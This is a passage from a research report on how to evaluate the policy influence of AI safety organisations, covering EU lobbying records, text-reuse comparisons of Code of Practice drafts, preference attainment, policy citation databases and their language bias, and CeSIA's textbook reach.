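The study can't settle any claim about the AI Act, because the period it covers ended two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Applying the same method to the Act would put small groups at a disadvantage. A lobby's score is the best match among all its papers, so an organisation with hundreds of papers has more chances of a high score than one with five. The researchers also used only English papers, which would exclude whatever CeSIA writes in French.

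### Contact that leaves no record

Much lobbying doesn't have to be logged, because MEPs must publish only scheduled meetings, not conversations in corridors or at receptions. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for fairer access to policymakers, reports that more than 60% of visits by fossil fuel lobbyists matched no declared meeting. The share for AI lobbyists could be quite different, but the figure suggests that the gap between visits and declared meetings can be large.

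The biggest omission from the Brussels records is probably lobbying of national governments. They negotiate EU laws in the Council, and lobbyists approach them in their own capitals. Corporate Europe Observatory learned that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent governments detailed papers on the AI Act only because Sweden released documents under its freedom of information law. Meta's paper ran to 134 pages and proposed new wording for dozens of articles. Safety groups also lobby national governments. In the Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in Germany's lobbying register, FLI stated that it wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models. FLI's later entry, published by the Bundestag (2026), lists three people who lobby but puts their combined time for 2025 at 0.00 full-time posts. CeSIA's most useful meetings may well have been with French ministries, since France was among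 the governments that resisted strict rules for general-purpose models.

Commission officials below management level do not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, although they do much of the drafting. Members of expert groups can also put forward an idea for months without holding a lobbying meeting, as can fellows whom training programmes place inside institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) described the expert group that advised on the AI Act as dominated by industry.

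Nearly 400 organisations took part in the Code of Practice process, but only the companies that make the models were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Others mostly submitted questions online, and civil society got one workshop near the end. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which reports this, presents the arrangement as evidence that officials sidelined civil society. A count of lobbying meetings would probably miss both kinds of workshop.

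### Why access can mislead in both directions

Officials and politicians often meet people who already agree with them. Transparency International EU (2025) found that MEPs on the left see more of civil society and those on the right prefer industry. This alone can make a group look influential. Suppose, for illustration, that among 100 MEPs, friendly ones back a clause 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time, whether or not they meet the group. If the group meets friendly MEPs more often than the others, the MEPs it meets will be more likely to back the clause than those it doesn't, even though the meetings have no effect.

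| | MEPs | Back the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, met the group | 20 | 18 |
| Friendly, didn't meet it | 20 | 18 |
| Others, met the group | 10 | 2 |
| Others, didn't meet it | 50 | 10 |

Of the 30 MEPs who met the group, 20 (67%) backed the clause, compared with 28 (40%) of the 70 who didn't meet it. The group could truthfully report that MEPs it met were much more likely to support its clause, even though it had changed no votes. If the group instead spent its time on opponents, the bias would run the other way, and the MEPs it met would be less likely to support the clause even if it had persuaded some of them.

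Timing can mislead in a similar way. In March 2023 the MEPs leading work on the AI Act proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and that month had the most meetings on AI, 67. Parliament later chose lighter duties instead, and Corporate Europe Observatory credits the lobbying. The lobbying may have caused the change, but lobbyists seek more meetings when a text is in dispute, and disputed texts are the most likely to change. Heavy lobbying and changes to the text would therefore coincide even if the meetings had no effect. Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for rules on the uses of AI and not on the underlying technology. The final Act still puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, even though industry had 84 of the 97 Commission meetings.

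An organisation can also have influence with very little access. An official who needs a definition of systemic risk can take it from a published paper without meeting the people who wrote it. This is more plausible for safety groups than for most lobbyists because safety groups work on technical questions that few officials have studied. Comparing submissions with the final text is a better way to find this kind of influence than checking registers and meeting logs.

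A meeting log is most useful for testing a group's specific claims. If the group says it persuaded a commissioner's cabinet in November 2023, the log should have an entry dated before the change in the text. A missing entry is strong evidence against that claim, because cabinets had to publish their meetings, but only weak evidence against a claim to have persuaded a junior official or a national ministry.

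### Japan and Korea

Japan and Korea have no lobbying register like the EU's and no general duty on officials to publish their meetings with outside groups. Korea largely bans paid lobbying of officials on someone else's behalf, and attempts to legalise and register the practice have failed.

Japan and Korea both publish records of formal proceedings. Japanese ministries post the membership and papers of their advisory councils, usually with minutes or a summary, along with responses to public consultations. Korea's National Assembly publishes committee minutes, which name the experts who speak at hearings. An evaluator could use these records to check whether anyone from a safety group sat on a council or gave evidence. Private conversations with officials in Tokyo or Seoul would leave no public trace, so a low count is weak evidence that a group lacked access.

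## Comparing consultation submissions with final AI rules

Segerie claims that CeSIA's recommendations went into the Code of Practice "verbatim". An evaluator can check this without interviewing anybody, by comparing CeSIA's submission with the drafts and the final text and looking for text reuse, meaning wording that two documents share. If CeSIA used a phrase first, the drafters may have taken it from CeSIA. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the Code, but journalists and researchers have used the method on other laws for more than a decade.

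### LobbyPlag and model bills

In 2013 the European Parliament was amending the draft General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noticed that some MEPs' amendments closely resembled lobbying papers. German journalists and programmers then built LobbyPlag, a website that put the matching passages side by side. Several MEPs had proposed text nearly identical to papers from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. But MEPs submitted almost 4,000 amendments and most failed, so LobbyPlag mainly showed whose wording MEPs were willing to propose.

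In the US, interest groups write "model bills" for state legislators to introduce as their own. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings conservative legislators together with companies. Researchers at the University of Chicago built a tool that searched state bills for passages from model bills. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law.

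Copying from model bills is easy to detect because the copied text is long, and a state legislator with few staff has good reason to copy it whole. Specialists drafted the Code in their own words from hundreds of comments, so any reused passages are likely to be short.

### Searching for reused text

The search has six steps.

1. Collect the submissions, every public draft and the final text, with their dates. Include submissions from groups that claim no influence, because nobody can credit a phrase to one organisation if thirty of them used it.
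2. Split each document into passages of about a sentence.
3. Remove boilerplate, such as titles of laws and standard legal phrases. One way is to weight each phrase by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the phrase. A phrase that appears in every document then counts for nothing.
4. Compare every passage in the submissions with every passage in the final text and score the similarity.
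5. Check the dates, and drop any match whose wording was already in an earlier draft or official document.
6. Rank the remaining matches and read the highest-scoring ones by hand.

There are three common ways to do the scoring in step 4. The simplest is to count shared word sequences. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of five-word sequences in two passages, the score is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

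which is 0 when they share no sequence and 1 when they share all of them. This is fast, but a single changed word can break five sequences. Local alignment, which biologists developed for comparing DNA and proteins, copes better with small edits. It finds the stretch where two passages match best, for example by adding 2 points for each shared word and subtracting 1 for each word that is skipped or replaced. The third way uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors like those Suresh and colleagues used to compare lobbying papers with speeches. Embeddings can find a paraphrase, but they also give high scores to passages that merely discuss the same subject.

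A large search will produce false matches. Suppose 354 submissions have 50 passages each and the final text has 200. That gives about 3.5 million pairs to compare. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 passes the threshold by chance, the evaluator gets about 35 false matches, which could outnumber the real ones.

Drafters also move text around. According to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, by the American think-tank CSIS, the second draft of the Code merged a separate safety report into the companies' safety frameworks. An evaluator therefore has to compare each passage with the whole previous draft, or moved text will look new.

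### One provision of the Code

The Code's list of systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, is a good test because its wording changed in every draft. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) traced the changes in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think-tank. The second draft split the risks into two tiers and put risks to infrastructure and fundamental rights in the lower one, called "additional risks for consideration". The third draft renamed this tier "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

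Suppose a company had commented on the second draft and proposed the phrase "risks for potential consideration". The table compares that phrase with both drafts, using two-word sequences because the phrase is so short.

| Company's phrase compared with | Shared two-word sequences (out of 3) | Local alignment score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | 1 | 5 |
| Third draft | 3 | 8 |

The company's phrase matches the third draft exactly, but three of its four words were already in the second draft, so the company could have supplied at most the word "potential". An evaluator who skipped step 5 would have credited it with the whole phrase. The one added word may still matter, since critics thought the new name made these risks look even more optional.

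The final Code then dropped the lower tier. A group that had asked for this got what it wanted, but comparing its submission with the final text would not show it, because the deletion left no wording to match. The evaluator can partly fix the problem by listing the passages removed in each draft and checking which submissions had asked for their removal.

### Other explanations for a match or a miss

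The drafters and the group may have used the same source. The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they drew on research on AI governance, other EU codes and industry practice. SaferAI's framework also drew on AI companies' safety practices, so it could resemble the Code even if no drafter had read it.

Final rules can also match a submission because they repeat wording from an existing law. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, pointed out that the word "trustworthy" had disappeared from the first draft of the Code. The final Code includes "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims, but this may not be due to ALLAI, since the phrase comes from the first article of the AI Act, which was already in force when ALLAI wrote.

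Sometimes a submission matches the final rules because the group copied the drafters. Comments on a draft usually quote it, and the quoted words will match the final text if the drafters kept them. Evaluators can catch this by checking dates if the draft was public, but not if the group heard the wording at a meeting and then put it in a report.

The drafters may also have borrowed a group's words for a duty they had already decided on. The Commission told participants in its feedback form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), that the final text should reflect their submissions "as far as possible". That gave the drafters a reason to use participants' wording even where that wording made little difference.

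An evaluator can weigh these explanations by estimating how likely the match would be under each. Suppose there is a 20% prior chance that the drafters took a passage from the group, and that the wording would match in 80% of such cases. If they took it from elsewhere, a distinctive phrase might still match 5% of the time and a stock legal phrase 50%. A match then raises the chance that the passage came from the group to 80% for the distinctive phrase, but only to 29% for the stock one. Even the 80% is only the chance that the wording came from the group, since the drafters might have included the same duty in different words without it.

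Finding no match between a submission and the final text is also weak evidence that the submission had no influence, because drafters paraphrase and people pass on ideas in conversation. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and they could comment aloud in working groups and answer the chairs' questions in polls. The chairs received 427 submissions before they wrote the first draft, 354 on that draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Influence from the first round is the hardest to find because there was no earlier draft to compare with the first one, so an evaluator can't tell which of its ideas the drafters already had.

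### Preference attainment

Preference attainment avoids the problem of wording by comparing positions. The evaluator places each organisation's position, the status quo and the outcome on the same scale and calculates

$$PA_i = |x_i - q| - |x_i - o|,$$

where $x_i$ is what organisation $i$ asked for, $q$ is the status quo and $o$ is the outcome. The score is positive if the outcome is closer to the organisation's position than the status quo was.

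A group's score is the distance from no law to what it asked for, minus the distance from what it asked for to the final law. If strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 10 and the final law is a 6, a group that asked for 10 scores $10 - 4 = 6$. A group that asked for 6 scores $6 - 0 = 6$ too, so the formula doesn't distinguish a group that got exactly what it wanted from one that wanted much more. A group that asked for 3 scores 0, and one that wanted no law scores $-6$.

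None of these scores depends on whether the organisation did anything, so a group that sent in one page gets the same score as a group that lobbied for three years if both asked for the same thing. To measure counterfactual impact, an evaluator would have to replace $q$ with the outcome that would have happened without the group. If the law would have been a 5 without the group that asked for 10, the group's impact is $5 - 4 = 1$, while its preference attainment is 6. The difference between the two measures is large whenever a law was coming anyway, as it very probably was in the EU.

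### Studies of the 2020 consultation

Evaluators also need to know what each organisation wanted, and the best data come from the consultation on the Commission's White Paper. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) started with the consultation's 1,216 contributions. They removed 460 from unidentified senders, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, which left 505. They used the answers to twelve closed questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Six asked how much the respondent worried about issues such as safety and discrimination, and six asked how important it was for the law to include requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping.

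| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted lighter rules, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. These findings are based on predicted averages from a statistical model.

Tallberg and colleagues studied preferences and made no claim about who got what they wanted. Their scores would be a poor basis for calculating preference attainment because almost all respondents are near the top of the scale and the Act has rules on nearly all the subjects they were asked about, so almost everyone would count as a winner. The twelve questions don't mention general-purpose models or loss of control. Of the six non-hub groups in this report, only The Future Society was already active.

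*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, used the position papers that organisations had attached to their answers. Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers and wrote rules that sorted their sentences into themes by keyword. For example, "human rights" counted towards fundamental rights and "certification" towards standards. This gave each paper a profile of how much weight it put on each theme, and an algorithm grouped the profiles into six clusters. Lake named them after their main concerns: rights, industry, technical governance, innovation, medical safety, and a mixed group.

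He applied the same rules to the White Paper and the final Act and compared each cluster's profile with both texts. The measure was cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}},$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the weights that two profiles put on theme $t$. It is 1 if both divide their attention in the same proportions and 0 if they have no theme in common. Similarity fell between the White Paper and the Act. It fell least for the technical governance cluster and most for the industry and innovation clusters, with the rights cluster in between.

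Lake concluded that proposals tend to survive if drafters can turn them into a duty or a procedure, while broad values and strategic aims tend to drop out, whoever proposes them. If he is right, a safety group that proposes precise clauses will often find something similar in the final law, because laws are made of precise clauses. Many of these matches would be weak evidence of the group's influence.

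I find the idea plausible, but the thesis is weak evidence for it. The keywords for the governance theme include "regulation", and the Act is referred to as "this Regulation" throughout its text. Unless Lake removed that phrase when cleaning the data, the theme would have grown just because the Act is a regulation. Keywords also can't separate support from opposition. In one of his examples, the rules put a sentence about informing citizens of the benefits of facial recognition, from a paper by the biometrics company IDEMIA, under the same theme as a complaint about facial recognition. The main text says the rules classified about 9% of sentences, but a table in the appendix implies about half. Lake also says the pattern was already there in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which he didn't analyse.

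The 114 papers he dropped, 26% of the total, were too short or not in English. They include one in German from the Austrian trade union federation. Another, with the file name "PAI_response_to_EC_White_Paper", is listed as German but may be an English paper that the filter misclassified.

Language models can read French and German, but their ratings of submissions may not measure what an evaluator intends. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) collected 857 submissions to the Commission's AI consultations from 2020 and 2021, of which 348 had both free text and questionnaire answers. They asked a language model, Qwen3.5, to rate each text from 0 to 5 on safety, rights and explainability, meaning whether people can understand an AI system's decisions. They repeated this five times, and the ratings agreed almost perfectly. But the ratings correlated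 only weakly with the same organisations' questionnaire answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The gap is partly because the model had to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while the questionnaire asked how worried the respondent was. Answers bunched near the top of a scale also lower correlations. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tested only one model on one policy area, and they don't treat the questionnaire as the truth either, but they do show that consistent ratings aren't necessarily correct.

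The gap also differed by type of organisation. On a standardised scale, business associations' texts scored 1.00 higher than their questionnaire answers, while public authorities' texts scored 0.70 lower. An evaluator who relied on the texts would therefore overestimate business associations' support for strict rules. The evaluator would also underestimate how much they disagree with safety groups and, if the final law is strict, overestimate their preference attainment.

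### Submissions and the drafts of the Code

The Code should be the best case for this kind of work because each of its three public drafts was followed by a round of comments. But no published study matches the submissions with the drafts. Torchio and Goodgeri come closest, but they compared the drafts with each other and described the main disputes. They also thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their brief, so it isn't independent evidence about either organisation.

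Several organisations have said they influenced the text. ACM, a large association of computing professionals, reported in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the drafters had taken up several recommendations from its European policy committee. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* makes a similar claim about most of that nonprofit's recommendations. These claims and Segerie's could all be true, because many organisations asked for the same things.

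For example, after the third draft of the Code, WITNESS, a digital-rights group, objected to a retreat from third-party evaluation as the default. The final Code requires external evaluation for new models with systemic risk, except those that are "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. Safety groups generally want external evaluation too, so WITNESS and a safety group could each list the requirement as a success.

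People can also disagree about what the outcome was. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation and others, shared the seven MEPs' objection to the third draft's voluntary measures on fundamental rights and made the same point about child sexual abuse material. Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the final version because it has no lower tier and requires companies to analyse whether such risks are systemic. But neither kind of risk is among the four that companies must always assess. One evaluator could score this as a win for the signatories and another as a partial defeat.

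Successes can also be temporary. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for users' rights in copyright, praised the third draft for deleting measures against model outputs that resemble protected works. The final Code calls for technical safeguards against infringing outputs, so COMMUNIA had lost at least part of this gain by July. An evaluator who stopped at the third draft would have given COMMUNIA too much credit.

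Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, more than three months before the final text came out. According to Torchio and Goodgeri, experts in the working groups found the process much less open from about the time of the third draft. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported complaints from MEPs about last-minute removals. Protection for whistleblowers, for example, is missing from the final version. Written comments may explain little of what changed in those three months, and only the drafters' accounts are likely to explain the rest.

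A bigger practical obstacle is that the Commission collected the comments through a private survey and doesn't seem to have published them. COMMUNIA and ALLAI put theirs online, but a group that wants to look influential could publish only its successful recommendations. A funder could ask CeSIA for dated copies of everything it submitted in each round and count the failures too. If two of its forty recommendations appeared word for word, the claim would be accurate but much less impressive than if thirty had.

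In Japan, ministries' published responses to consultations are better evidence than any similarity score, because officials often reply to each comment and may state whether they changed the text as a result. The responses tend to merge similar comments and leave out names, though, so an evaluator would need ALIGN's own copy of its comment to find the matching reply.

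## Counting citations of research, and their bias by language and venue

Officials can find ideas in published research as well as in consultation replies, and companies may adopt a research group's safety test. Evaluators use "uptake" to mean documented use of research by an official body, a company or other researchers. The easiest way to measure it is to count policy citations, which are references to the research in government reports, think-tank papers and similar documents. Two commercial databases, Altmetric and Overton, collect them. Both miss more citations in some languages than in others, and they cover work published outside journals less fully than journal articles. A Tokyo group can therefore look less influential than a London group even if officials use its research equally often.

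### How the databases find citations

Overton, which launched in 2019, is the larger of the two. It reports more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources (a source is usually one website) and about 28 million citations to scholarly work. It collects documents written mainly for policymakers as well as those written by them, so a reference in a think-tank report counts as a policy citation even if no official read the report.

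Overton's software looks for references by scoring each paragraph on features such as author names, journal titles and phrases like "et al.". If the total is high enough, it extracts the likely title, source and year and searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. It accepts a search result only if the result is similar enough to the paragraph.

Strict thresholds prevent false matches but miss more real references, and Overton prefers to miss some. It aims to get at least 98% of matches right and to find at least 80% of references (*How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*). Overton says it finds 95% or more of the references in most English-language sources that cite journal articles.

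Altmetric finds policy citations by looking for links and publication identifiers and by comparing reference lists with Crossref. In 2022 it tracked 514 policy sources in roughly 30% of the world's countries. Its older data contain many errors. In *How accurate are policy document mentions?*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2020) checked 2,079 of its records from 2018 by hand and found that 13% were false positives. When researchers at the University of Sheffield checked their 21 papers with the most policy citations, they found that seven did not belong on the list (LSE Impact Blog, 2018). A group with a dozen citations can check them all by hand in a morning.

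Small organisations also have trouble getting their own reports into the database. According to *What are your criteria for adding new sources?*, Overton admits governments, think tanks and intergovernmental bodies that publish regularly, but considers other nonprofits case by case, partly by whether official documents often cite them. This is somewhat circular, because Overton can match a reference to a policy report only if the report is already in its database. AI Safety Asia's report with Brookings probably has an advantage. The same text on the Manila group's own website might never get a citation that Overton could count.

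### Coverage by country and language

According to Overton's *How international are your sources?*, as of August 2025 about 62% of its documents came from the US, the UK, Japan, Canada, Germany or France, and another 13% from international organisations. Overton also notes that think tanks and NGOs are concentrated in London, Washington, New York and Brussels. A group in Manila therefore has far fewer indexed organisations nearby that might cite it than a group in Brussels.

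The most detailed independent count, *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses a copy of the Overton database from June 2025. English documents made up 67.1% of the total but contained 83.3% of the scholarly references. French documents made up 6.0% of the total and Japanese documents 4.1%. Japan ranked fourth by number of documents, after the US, international organisations and Spain, but Overton could identify relatively few references in Japan's documents.

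Some of the gap comes from the software, though Japanese officials may also cite less research. According to Overton's *Documents in different languages*, its rules work best on Western-style references and can miss local sources in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic documents. If a Japanese ministry translates the title of an English paper it cites, the software can't match the title and ignores the reference unless there is a link or identifier. Publishing in English therefore doesn't fully protect a Tokyo researcher from the bias. French documents are less affected, so CeSIA is probably better covered than ALIGN.

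Figures from Overton and from Murat and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the software misses outside English. Of every 100 references it finds, about 83 are in English documents and 17 in others. If it finds 95% of the references in English documents, there are about 88 of those in total. If it finds only 80% of all references, its minimum target, there are 125 overall, so 37 are in documents in other languages. It would then find 17 of those 37, or about 45%. The real share may well be higher, because 80% is a minimum, and it presumably differs a lot between French and Japanese.

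Government documents rarely cite research in any language. Murat and colleagues found at least one scholarly reference in 4.7% of them, compared with 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% of those from think tanks. A group that reports 30 policy citations should therefore say how many came from governments, because the rest could be from think tanks that share its views.

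Even among government documents, citations go mostly to work from a few rich countries. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026, *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*) studied 1.2 million government documents that cited at least one source. Of the scholarly works cited, 43% had at least one author at a US institution. The median cited paper also had 13 times as many academic citations as comparable papers, so officials mostly cite research that is already well known, possibly because it is better or easier to find. They warn that the database adds to the pattern, because it is more likely to include documents cited by those already in it.

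Academic citations have a similar bias. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared about 5.9 million records that appear in both Web of Science, a commercial index, and OpenAlex, a free one. Each index labelled more than 99% of them as English. The sample probably understates how much non-English work OpenAlex has, because it contains only papers in both indexes. But *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that few of the works it examined from France and South Korea were in languages other than English, although both countries have national databases of their own research. OpenAlex had also labelled some non-English papers as English.

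*The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) cites earlier studies which found that the older commercial indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, also favour the natural sciences, engineering and medicine over the social sciences. In policy research, a Korean-language article on AI law would be at a disadvantage for both its language and its subject.

### Correcting for missing citations

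Suppose that an index finds 90% of the times a paper is used in English documents and 45% of the times a paper is used in Japanese ones, and that officials have used two papers 20 times each.

| | Paper used in English documents | Paper used in Japanese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Real uses | 20 | 20 |
| Share the index finds | 90% | 45% |
| Citations in the index | 18 | 9 |
| Corrected estimate | 20 | 20 |
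| Typical error in the estimate | 1.5 | 4.9 |

The raw counts make the first paper look twice as useful. The correction divides the number of citations found, $n$, by the coverage, $c$:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{c}$$

The last row of the table is the standard deviation, $\sqrt{N(1-c)/c}$, where $N$ is the number of real uses. This formula holds if the index finds or misses each use independently.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of $c$. If coverage in Japanese were really 30%, nine citations would mean 30 uses. The estimate has to account for both documents the index never collected and references it failed to match. An index that collects 60% of the relevant documents and matches 75% of their references finds 45% of the uses. Overton's published targets are only for matching. An evaluator could estimate $c$ by collecting, say, 50 Japanese government documents on AI by hand and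 counting how many of their references are in the index.

Dividing by coverage can't correct the count for a paper with no recorded citations, because the result is still zero. If officials used a paper twice, the chance that the index missed both uses is 1% in English and 30% in Japanese. Small counts are common. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, found that 58% of the papers from 2010 to 2014 with any policy citations had exactly one.

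The other common correction is to compare each paper only with others in the same language and year. If the index misses the same share of citations for all of them, their ranking within that group is still right. But this method can't show whether the best Japanese paper had more influence than an average English one. It also mishandles English papers by Japanese authors, because it compares them with other English papers although the officials who use them write in Japanese.

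There may also be too few papers to compare. Szomszor and Adie required at least 250 cited papers for each subject and year. In economics, 95% of the combinations of subject and year met that minimum, but in computer science only 28% did, counting all languages together. A comparison group of Japanese papers on AI safety would be far smaller.

Citation counts are a problem for all the non-hub groups in this report because the groups are young. Policy documents cite papers that are about ten years old on average, according to Szomszor and Adie, and most of these groups started between 2021 and 2024. Comparing papers from the same year helps, but these groups probably haven't yet received most of the citations they will ever get.

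### Reports, preprints and other work outside journals

Much of what small safety groups write never appears in a journal. A policy brief can get citations in Overton if its publisher is one of Overton's sources. Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, are harder to match. Overton says it can't match scholarly papers that aren't in Crossref unless it holds them separately as policy documents, and the main preprint server for AI research registers its papers with a different agency, DataCite. If a preprint later appears in a journal, a reference to the preprint may not lead to the published version.

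Workshop papers at AI conferences often have no identifier, and neither do posts on forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers discuss much of their work. Contributions to technical standards are even harder to trace, because committees usually keep drafts private and published standards don't normally list who proposed each clause. A group that spent two years on a European standard for AI risk management could have changed what companies must do and still have no citations.

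GovAI and other hub organisations also publish preprints and forum posts, so this bias isn't purely geographic. But a larger organisation has the resources to turn a preprint into a journal article, and its reports are more likely to come from a publisher that Overton already tracks. For a team of seven, a year of peer review may not be worth the effort if the law will be final in six months.

### Citations without influence, and influence without citations

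Officials often cite research to support a decision they have already made, and the document would have reached the same conclusion without it. Others copy a reference from an earlier report or list it as background reading. These citations all count equally, so Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger do not claim to have measured the effect of research on policy.

Advice can also be influential without being cited. Laws don't have bibliographies, and Murat and colleagues found that documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research. SMU Libraries, at a university in Singapore, gives the example of David Chan, a professor whom speakers in Singapore's parliament have mentioned without citing any article. A search for his name would find these mentions, but a count of citations to his papers would miss them.

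The best quantitative check is on British research grants. For each of 67,702 projects, Szomszor and Adie compared the number of policy citations to the project's papers with the number of policy outcomes that the researchers had reported to their funders. The correlation was 0.42 overall, 0.66 for engineering and physical sciences and 0.26 for arts and humanities.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Only 7% of the projects reported any policy outcome, and larger projects tend to have more papers, citations and outcomes to report, which would produce a correlation even if citations did not measure influence. Both sides of the comparison are also British. Adie founded Overton. There seems to be no similar study for Japan or Korea.

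### Stronger signs of uptake

Some kinds of use are more informative because they take effort. If a public AI safety institute runs a group's software in an official evaluation, its staff have had to install the software, test it and defend the results. Someone assessing the group's impact can look for such use in the institute's published methods, or ask the institute what it would have used instead. The impact is much larger if the institute would have had to skip the test than if it could have used a similar free tool.

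A standard that adopts a group's method is even stronger evidence, because companies and national bodies had to agree to it and it affects everyone who follows the standard. But agreement takes years, and committees often choose methods that are already common in industry and would have been in the standard anyway. Matching the standard's wording to the group's work, as with the Code of Practice, can help show where the method came from.

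Teachers who choose a textbook also commit to using it for a term. All three signs are better evidence than a grant applicant's forecast of future uptake, but each still needs a baseline. Textbooks are a useful example because CeSIA has published figures for its own.

### CeSIA's textbook

The *AI Safety Atlas* is a free online book introducing the field, written by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) with funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work. CeSIA reports that it has directly reached more than 1,000 students, and Segerie's CV repeats the figure. The published breakdown is more informative.

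| Readers | CeSIA's figure | Connection to CeSIA | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS Paris and Saclay, two French universities | About 100 a year | CeSIA teaches the course | The same course with lecture notes |
| ML4Good, a series of training camps | 250 a year | CeSIA's team created it | The camps' earlier materials |
| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | 30 to 50 per cohort | The book thanks the organiser | Another free text |
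| AI Safety Collab, a training programme | More than 300 in one quarter of 2025 | No known founding link | Another free text |
| Independent readers | 7,300 a year | None | Unknown |

CeSIA published all of these numbers, and nobody outside the organisation appears to have checked them. The four courses had about 700 students in total. The other 300 or so may have come from earlier years or smaller courses, but CeSIA doesn't say.

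Half of the 700 were in programmes that CeSIA runs or created. *Announcing CeSIA* explains that the team first offered the accredited courses in France, then began turning them into the textbook. It also describes the ML4Good camps as the start of CeSIA's work, although other organisers have since repeated them in many places. CeSIA attributes the universities' use of the book to "organic adoption with minimal marketing", but that description doesn't fit well when an author assigns his own textbook.

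The Vancouver course is more independent, but not completely. Josh Thorsteinson, whom CeSIA quotes as its organiser, is also in the book's acknowledgements. He may have helped with the book because he liked it, or chosen it because he had helped. CeSIA also says that institutions come back "semester after semester", but doesn't name the terms. If it did, this would be the most convincing evidence, because a teacher who has used a book once knows whether it works.

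Enrolment also doesn't show how many people did the reading. More than 300 people took part in AI Safety Collab, but online courses often lose many of their participants. CeSIA offers certificates bearing its name and the course provider's, and the conditions usually include attending at least 80% of sessions and reading the textbook. The number of certificates would therefore measure reading better than the number of students, although some people will claim to have read chapters they skipped.

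The figure of 7,300 independent readers is a projection from website statistics. It equals 20 new visitors a day for a year, though CeSIA doesn't publish its calculation. A visitor who uses a phone and a laptop may count twice, and one who leaves after ten seconds may count as a reader.

What readers would have used instead matters more than any of these corrections. Other free introductions already existed in English, including reading lists from BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety courses, and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. If nine in ten of the 300 AI Safety Collab students would otherwise have read one of those, the *Atlas* gave 30 people an introduction they would have missed and gave the other 270 a different one. It could still be valuable if it is much better than the alternatives, but we would need to compare what students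 learned from each to know.

The book probably made little difference to the hundred or so students in Paris and Saclay, because the course came first. The course may have mattered more. CeSIA says its courses are the first and only accredited ones on AI safety in France, and if so, many of these students would otherwise have had no teaching on the subject. A funder would do better to ask CeSIA how many of them had planned to study AI safety before they enrolled.

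## Process tracing and interviews with officials

Meeting logs can show that a group reached an official, and a text comparison can show that the group's wording appeared in a rule, but neither explains how the contact led to the wording. Political scientists use process tracing to study such links. They break a causal claim about a single case into steps and look for evidence of each one. Some of that evidence is in documents and much of the rest is in officials' memories, so evaluators usually have to conduct interviews as well.

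### Testing a claim step by step

Suppose a group claims that its paper put a duty to report serious incidents into an AI law. Testing the claim takes four steps.

1. State the causal chain. The group published its paper in March, an official on the drafting team read it, she wrote the duty into the April draft because of it, and the duty survived the negotiations.
2. List what each link should have left behind, such as a dated paper, an email to the official, the draft in which the duty first appears, and notes of any attempt to delete it.
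3. State the rival explanations and what they would have left behind. The drafters might have copied the duty from a law on product accidents, or a minister might have demanded it after a scandal.
4. Weigh the evidence for the claim against the evidence for its rivals.

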